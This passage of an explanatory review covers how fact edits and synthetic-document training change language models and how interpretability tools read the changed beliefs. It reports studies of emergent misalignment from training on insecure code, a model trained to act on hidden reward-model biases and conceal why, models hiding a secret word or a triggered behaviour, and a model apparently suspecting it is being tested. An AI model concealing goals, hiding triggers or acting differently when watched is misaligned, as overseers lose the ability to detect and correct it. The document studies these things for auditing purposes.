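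A simple calculation suggests how this could happen. Suppose the model treats the answers as the work of one writer, either a modern one who would use an outdated bird name 1 percent of the time or a nineteenth-century one who would use it 90 percent of the time. Each outdated name then multiplies the odds that the writer is from the nineteenth century by 90. If those odds start at one to a million, three names bring them almost to even, and a fourth makes them about 66 to 1 in favour. After a few hundred examples, a nineteenth-century writer would be almost certain.

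But the examples could equally well have come from a modern writer who likes old names for birds and is up to date about everything else. No list of birds can distinguish the two explanations. Which one the model adopts depends on the probability it assigned to each before the training, just as two small probabilities determined whether the model would place the Eiffel Tower at the 1889 fair. Someone who read the whole list would find nothing wrong with it except that some of the names were old.

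The case shows that narrow training can produce a broad and fairly coherent change that appears nowhere in the training text. It is a weaker example of alien beliefs. Betley and colleagues trained the model on names rather than a statement, and the training may have made the model play a character rather than changed its beliefs. The resulting outlook is also one that real people once held, so anyone who has read a Victorian novel could recognise it from a few answers and guess much of the rest. That would not be possible with an outlook no human had ever held.

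Other narrow training has had broad effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* cites several experiments in which models trained on insecure code or risky financial advice went on to behave badly in many unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Even an editor who knew of these cases could not safely predict the next one, because the same text can have opposite effects on two versions of one model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same training on insecure code to copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining. Some copies became more likely to choose a misaligned answer and others slightly less likely, and the effect changed direction repeatedly as pretraining went on. In another test, the model trained on statements about where an unnamed city lies in relation to other cities,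 and then had to name it. Success again varied between copies. A person therefore cannot foresee the effects of an edit by studying its text alone.

#### Do false statements have the same effect?

A single false statement may lead an edited model to form a coherent picture of the world that the editor didn't foresee. The clearest hints come from transcripts that Sutradhar and Roger published of models with a false fact in the prompt's facts tag. In one, the false fact was that the *Titanic* sank near Hawaii in 1925 after hitting a whale. A user asked how the planned voyage would have differed from an Atlantic crossing. The model replied that the ship's owners had rebuilt it in 1920 and that a route from Southampton to Honolulu had opened in 1923. The editor hadn't written either claim, but both help explain why the ship was in the Pacific.

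In another transcript, the tag stated that Bill Gates had founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. A user objected that, according to Apple's own history, the company was founded in Cupertino in 1976. The model answered that Gates had left his post at Microsoft two years before founding Apple, and that people connect the company with Cupertino because of a rebranding in 2006. It then mentioned that Rob Janoff had designed Apple's logo in 1977, which is 18 years before the founding date in the tag.

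The Apple answer is probably more typical of these models. They generate details that defend the edited fact against the immediate objection, whether or not those details fit their other answers. Such details count as beliefs only if the model gives them consistently, and we can't tell that from a single transcript. Sutradhar and Roger also mention, without giving figures, that most of their models trained on one false fact could not maintain a consistent invented world.

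The evidence for coherent but alien beliefs is therefore weak. The one good example of a coherent and surprising change produced a familiar outlook and didn't start from a false statement. Experiments on false statements have mostly found patchy or contradictory changes, but most of them tested only consequences listed in advance. The models were also small, and stronger ones may reconcile an edit with their other beliefs more often.

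### Damage to the sense of what is true

Some effects of an edit are too general to list as changes to particular beliefs. The experimenter who trained Llama on false facts also applied the probe to 40 very simple statements, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China and that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. In the unedited 8B model, the probe assigned an average probability of 0.90 to true statements and 0.02 to false ones, a gap of 0.88. After SDF, the gap fell to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the false fact. In the 3B model, it fell from 0.86 to between 0.76 and 0.79.

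In the 3B model, activations for false statements moved towards true, while in the 8B model the main change was that true statements scored lower. Fitting a new probe to the edited models did not restore the gap between true and false statements, so the training had not merely rotated the direction that represents truth.

Training the 8B model on false documents reduced the gap by 0.15 on average, but training it on mathematics problems, which were not meant to be false, reduced it by 0.13. Training on any unfamiliar sort of text may therefore have a similar effect. The experimenter attributed the loss to the falsity of the documents, because training on dialogues about booking flights or on ordinary helpful conversations did not change the gap. Synthetic documents in the same style about something true would have been a better control, but the experimenter did not try them.

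#### Telling real things from invented ones

Peter Nutter and colleagues devised a more direct test in 2026, as part of a project on moving beliefs from one version of a model to another. They ask the model whether something is real or fictional, begin its answer with "It is", and compare the probabilities of the next word:

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

Sutradhar and Roger ran this test on Qwen3-8B. They paired 24 invented things with real ones of the same type, such as the mineral orrenite with olivine, and the Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. Their reality separation score is the average p for the real things minus the average p for the invented ones. The score is 1 if the model can always tell them apart and 0 if it can't at all.

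| Model | Average p, real things | Average p, invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| SDF on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |

The SDF models remained confident that olivine and the Irrawaddy are real, but they became much more likely to believe that orrenite is too. The change was much smaller for famous fictional places and people such as Hogwarts and Darth Vader. Their average p rose only from 0.002 to 0.06, presumably because a model's training data includes many texts that treat Hogwarts as fiction and none that mention orrenite.

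The models probably learned this from the documents. For a model trained on them, thousands of confident pages about something absent from its earlier training are good evidence that unfamiliar names tend to refer to real things. The documents never state this, and the statement that the editor chose mentions neither orrenite nor the Ondari River. The prompt-conditioned model was trained on documents about roughly a thousand facts but was less affected, perhaps because the tag provided another explanation for the documents, or because its training also included ordinary requests.

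Sutradhar and Roger found no loss on three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic, so an editor who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. It could be serious in use, because a model that more readily believes in invented minerals may also more readily believe in invented medicines or court cases.

#### After a thousand edits

People who maintain a model would want to correct many facts over time, and the damage can build up. In early work on small models, Hase and colleagues found that making ten edits in a row was already much harder than making one. With ordinary finetuning on facts from Wikidata, the model gave the desired answer for 98 percent of edited facts after single edits, but for 57 percent after ten. The share of its other answers that stayed the same fell from 59 to 26 percent.

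Newer methods can make far more edits without such obvious harm. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 successive edits to the seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 and then examined 174 facts that none of the edits had touched. For each fact, Anand showed the model a passage that supported or contradicted what it remembered, and measured how far the passage swayed it:

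M = log P(other answer | question, passage) − log P(remembered answer | question, passage)

If M is well above zero, the model follows a passage that gives the other answer, and if M is well below zero, it answers from memory. A model that judges evidence well should have very different values of M for a genuine update and an unsupported claim. After the edits, the values of M became more similar. With a gentle form of finetuning, their spread across facts fell by 36 percent when the passage contained a plain false claim.

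Anand also tested whether the model's confidence still indicated when it was right. Suppose a model makes four decisions and gets one wrong. If the mistake is its least confident decision, the error rate is 0 percent for its one, two or three most confident decisions and 25 percent for all four, an average of about 6 percent. If the mistake is its most confident decision, the error rates are 100, 50, 33 and 25 percent, an average of 52 percent. The model's accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second its confidence is misleading.

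The gentle finetuning raised this average by 10.7 percentage points, while random changes of the same size to the weights raised it by 0.5. The edited model's score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, did not change. Random damage severe enough to cut the MMLU score from 63 to 37 percent harmed the weighing of evidence less than the edits did. The edited model did become much worse at predicting ordinary text, but Anand could not find any general measure of damage that accounted for the result.

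The gentle finetuning made the model less likely to accept information that contradicted its answers, and MEMIT made it more likely to, but both harmed its judgement about equally. In a further test, each question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one. The unedited model answered 59 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 47 percent after gentle finetuning and 45 percent after MEMIT. Real searches would seldom return such a difficult set, so the damage would show less often in practice than in this test.

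There is fairly good evidence that many successive edits do this kind of harm when they are made by direct weight editing or light finetuning. Anand found the harm with two sets of facts and two model families, although in the second family its size varied threefold depending only on the order of the edits. Anand did not test SDF.

AlphaEdit had the worst result, despite its mathematical guarantee for preserved facts. After 1,000 edits, Qwen2.5's MMLU score was about what it would get by guessing, and it correctly answered only 3 percent of the questions with three documents. Anand had used less text than the published method does to estimate which directions to protect, which may have contributed. The usual checks did not detect the damage, since every edited fact still passed its test and the scores for neighbouring facts looked normal.

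## Reading the edited beliefs inside the model

Test questions cover only what someone thought to ask, and the ones used on Anand's edited models missed the damage. If people could read a model's beliefs directly, they would not have to guess where an edit had gone wrong.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues for research of this kind, which would describe an AI system by the claims it believes, doubts or wants to be true. He calls recording such attitudes "thought logging". He also distinguishes beliefs that are active at a given moment from those that are only available, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a language model, the activations would hold the active beliefs and the weights the rest. Most existing tools read activations, so they can show an edited belief only while the model is processing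 text that brings it up.

### Does access to every weight make a model a white box?

Anyone who runs an open model can read all its weights and record all its activations. In 2023 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that this makes language models white boxes, systems whose inner workings can be inspected, rather than black boxes, which can be studied only through their inputs and outputs.

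Critics compared a model to a compiled program. Compiling turns a programmer's code into machine instructions and drops the names and comments that explained it. Someone can read and change every instruction without knowing what the program does. A language model is arguably harder to understand, because nobody wrote a readable version of it.

Defenders of the label reply that a model is differentiable. Its output changes smoothly with its weights and activations, so derivatives show how much a small change to either would raise or lower the probability of a given word. Training depends on these derivatives, and so does ROME's search for a value that makes a model answer "Rome". Programmers have no similar way to work out which machine instruction to change.

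The reply is a good argument that people can change models, but a weaker one that they can read them. ROME used derivatives to find an edit that made the model answer "Rome", but those derivatives didn't reveal that the model would still list the Eiffel Tower among the sights of Paris. Derivatives can also help people read a model, but only if someone converts them into a form people can understand.

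### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use derivatives to turn an activation into a list of words. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. For each layer they calculate one such table, J:

J = the average change in the final layer's activations per small change in this layer's activations

The average covers every position in a thousand ordinary texts and, for each position, every position after it. Reading an activation means multiplying it by J and applying the model's usual last step, which scores every word in the model's vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later.

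The averaging matters because the same activation has different effects in different texts. For example, an activation that represents a spider might make "eight" more likely in a question about legs and "spider" more likely in a question about webs. Over a thousand texts, effects specific to one question mostly average out, and the increase in the likelihood of "spider" remains.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens by changing the activations it read. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider part of the activations with the ant part changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that also required an unstated step, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent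 in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

In another test, they replaced France with China, and the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to match. ROME's edits rarely carried over to related questions so well. Unlike those edits, though, the swap changes which country the model represents during a single prompt and leaves its beliefs about France unchanged. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, animals, months and numbers, it worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength.

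#### Does the model mark an edited fact as false?

Sutradhar and Roger used the lens to check whether their prompt-conditioned models went along with a false fact while internally marking it as false. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", and Chinese equivalents, appeared in the middle layers as the model processed an answer.

The original model showed a clear signal when the tag contained a false fact. An ordinary SDF model showed this signal for false facts it had not been trained on, but not for the one it had. The prompt-conditioned model and the version trained through reinforcement learning not to mention the tag both treated a false fact in the tag much like a true one. The original model would not normally write answers that accept a false fact, so Sutradhar and Roger had it process answers written by the prompt-conditioned model. The difference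 between the two models therefore can't come from only one of them having written "that is wrong".

This is useful evidence against pretence, particularly for the version trained with reinforcement learning, whose answers alone are hard to trust. As a side effect, the trained models' signal was weaker than the original model's when the false statement was in the prompt but outside the tag. They may have become less sensitive to falsehoods in general, which would fit the damage that SDF does to a model's sense of what is real.

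#### What the lens leaves out

The part of the activations that the lens reads accounts for at most 10 percent of their variation, and a model can act on information outside it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the part the lens reads. The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But it continued the passage in Spanish when asked to, and it still detected an inserted French sentence.

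They list recalling a single fact among the tasks a model can do without using what the lens reads. Many edited facts can be recalled this way. A model could recall 450°F as the baking temperature for a cake without the lens showing anything about whether it treats the figure as true.

The basic lens also gives only single tokens, so it can show "false" but not "someone moved the tower to Rome in 1950". Sutradhar and Roger had to decide in advance which words to count, so they learned only whether the model marked one fact as false, not what else it had come to believe.

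### Activation oracles

Researchers train a second language model to describe activations in whole sentences. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains a copy of the model, called the oracle, to answer questions about the original's activations. The user runs the edited model on a text, records its activations at one layer, and inserts them into the oracle's prompt before a question, which the oracle answers in ordinary English.

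The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions the model had received, and others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

Critics suspected that earlier tools only reconstructed the text the model had read. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested whether the oracle could recover facts that were not in the text. They finetuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, which included each person's favourite food, sport and board game. They then gave a finetuned model a prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for her favourite food. The oracle had never trained on activations from a finetuned model.

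With open models, the oracle gave the right answer about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for a copy without the training. With Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35 percent. The oracle could therefore read some of the finetuned knowledge, but the finetuned open models gave the right answer over 80 percent of the time when asked directly, so asking works much better for facts that a model will state.

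The oracle is more useful with a model trained to withhold information. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on models trained to help a user guess a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle's answer was correct 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals.

An oracle also outputs a guess when it lacks the answer, because it was never trained to express uncertainty. Even with an oracle, someone still has to think of asking about Maria Silva's favourite food, which was the original difficulty.

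### Turning activations into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, takes in an activation and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match:

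score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the score is 0.7. The NLAs for Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two copies could in principle get a high score by developing a private code, in which the descriptions don't mean what they appear to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

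#### Editing the description

The reconstructor turns text into activations, so a person can edit the description and put the resulting activations back into the model. This comes close to editing a belief inside the model by changing a statement.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the end of that line, the NLA's description suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the model's activation:

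new activation = old activation + strength × (reconstruction of the edited text − reconstruction of the original text)

When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one comparing the hunger to "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

A second experiment comes closer to editing a belief. The prompt said even numbers would earn a reward, and when the user asked for an odd number, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and added the difference between the two descriptions at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change had less effect. The edit did not specify an odd answer, so the model apparently used the changed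 information to choose. The original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, though, and did not appear in the public version of the model.

These edits last for one prompt and leave the weights unchanged. The description also can't fully replace the activation. In the rhyming test, replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference to it, had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on Haiku 3.5. No other method in this field lets a person read a sentence about the model's state, change it and often get roughly the expected result. But the edit fails half the time, and the original sentence may be wrong.

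#### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model has just read. For example, the verbalizer described a passage on Korean historical records as referring to a particular chronicle, which the passage never named. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims.

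Someone inspecting an edit often needs the details. A description like "something about the Eiffel Tower and Rome" is too vague to show whether the model believes that Eiffel built the tower there or that someone moved it. People can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but they have nothing to check a claim about the model's beliefs against.

#### Finding an implanted study

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also applied an NLA to a model with an implanted falsehood. The model, a version of Haiku 3.5, had been trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was for chocolate in recipes. Further training had taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why.

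The NLA trained only on ordinary text, not the synthetic documents, though it started as a copy of the edited model, so its weights may have contained some trace of them. Its descriptions still mentioned biases in reward models, and sometimes the Oxford study by name, even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?" An AI agent using the NLA could identify the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing any training data.

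The NLA did not help the agent find significantly more of the individual habits, such as adding chocolate. It was good at showing what the model had learned about but much worse at showing what followed from it. The results also depended on the layer. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not the idea that they came from reward models.

Running an NLA over everything isn't practical either, because it generates about 500 tokens per activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, so an editor would still have to choose which texts to run the model on.

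### Comparing the model before and after

Someone with both the original and the edited model can look only at what changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both models on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the edit and averaged the difference between the models' activations at each of the first five tokens.

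They read this difference in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that makes a model name the word it has just received. For a small model trained on the cake documents, the words included "culinary" and "masterful". Second, they added the difference to the edited model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began writing about a method for baking cakes.

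Minder and colleagues gave GPT-5 these results for 33 finetuned models and asked it what each model had been trained on. Twenty were SDF models with false facts. The table shows how often GPT-5 identified the general subject (at least 2 points out of 5) and most of the details (at least 4).

| What GPT-5 had | General subject | Most details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
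| Activation differences and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| 50 prompts to both models, no differences | 39% | 1% |

For the SDF models, the "details" were the key facts in the synthetic documents, such as the oven temperature. The grading did not cover unintended consequences, so if an edited model had also started to believe in the mineral orrenite, GPT-5 would have received no credit for identifying this.

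The method's success also depends on how the editor trained the model. Adding just one ordinary web page for every ten synthetic documents made the traces much weaker. With equal numbers, as in Slocum and colleagues' usual recipe, GPT-5 never averaged more than 2 points, so at best it typically identified the subject without the details. The traces seem to come from the same tendency that made their model bring up Relyvrio unasked. Minder and colleagues found that removing the difference made the models worse at predicting the synthetic documents, and made two of the three better at predicting ordinary text.

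Comparing activations is therefore a good way to detect a crude edit. It works less well on a careful edit, although the edited belief may be just as firm.

#### Reading the weights themselves

Comparing a model's weights before and after finetuning doesn't require choosing a text to run the model on. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter, a small addition to a model's weights, that makes a finetuned model describe its finetuning. They made thousands of finetuned models with known changes and trained the adapter to make each one describe its change correctly.

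In one experiment, each model had a hidden topic that it brought up only when a message began with a certain code. One model answered with references to American basketball. With the adapter, a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model scored 4.76 out of 5 at naming its topic, compared with 1.21 when asked directly without it. In another experiment, each model had trained on 100 invented news stories that shared a headline it had never seen. With an adapter trained for that task, the same kind of model scored 4.22 at stating the headline.

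The adapters worked only on the kind of change they were trained on. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models, so neither did much better than asking the model a plain question. Training an adapter to report unintended consequences would presumably require many edited models whose unintended consequences people had already worked out.

Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the code that set off the hidden behaviour. It failed in all 100 cases for each of the five models they tried. They suggest that finding the code may be harder than finding the topic, because the model only needs to recognise the code, not produce it. To foresee an edit's effects, a person needs to know when it will affect an answer as well as what it is about, and this method gave only the topic.

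### Putting the definition back into the prompt

We need a way to tell good descriptions from ones that only sound right. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) present a simple test in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They add an invented word to a model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. The training examples pair a request for "a [new word] answer" with, say, an answer one sentence long. They then ask the model what the word means.

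To check the model's definition of a new word, the researchers put the definition into the prompt in place of the word and tested whether the model behaved the same way. They tried seven concepts, including flattery, refusals and deliberately wrong answers. On average, the new word moved the model's answers 92 percent of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples. The model's longer definitions moved them 83 percent, and its first one-word synonym only 25 percent.

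Models can often describe what they have learned well enough for the description to work. The exception was a word for answers that use "like" very often. The word worked fully, but its definition had only about a third of the effect.

A definition can also work without making sense to people. When Hewitt and colleagues asked the model for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, it suggested "lack". They then asked it for "a lack answer", and the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median length also fell, from 37 sentences to 4, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never trained on the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A person who read "lack" in a description of a model would probably misunderstand it, even though the description would pass the test.

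The experiment involved styles of answering rather than edited facts, but the same test would suit edits. An editor could ask an edited model what it now believes about the Eiffel Tower, give that description to the original model, and compare the two models' answers to many questions. Where the answers differed, the description would have left something out, although some differences would come from the method, because in-context edits and weight edits behave differently when challenged. The editor would still have to choose the questions, but could do so at random or have another model write thousands.

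### Why a readout needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to looking for beliefs mainly inside the model. They think current methods are too fragile to show whether a model has beliefs or desires, and want interpretability to start from behaviour.

In the experiment with the Spanish passage, the lens showed "French" after the exchange, and the model called the passage French but continued writing in Spanish. The readout alone therefore doesn't tell us what the model believes about the passage. The model's behaviour doesn't give a simple answer either, but it shows which tasks depend on the changed information. Gurnee and colleagues could interpret the word "spider" with more confidence because changing it also changed the number of legs the model gave.

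Behaviour can mislead too, especially when a model conceals something. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They couldn't check these signs directly, so they rewrote test questions to look more like real requests. The signs then became rarer or stayed about as common. A readout is more trustworthy if it changes when the belief should change. A readout of an edited belief should change when the editor makes the edit and change back when she undoes it.

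If a belief is a claim that a model consistently acts on, an internal readout can at most be evidence of how the model will act. It can still suggest new questions to investigate, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs for this purpose. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one such conversation, the user mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before that point, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected a fault in the training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. These examples had unintentionally taught the model to guess a user's native language. The NLA helped to explain the problem, but people had first noticed it because the model replied in Russian.
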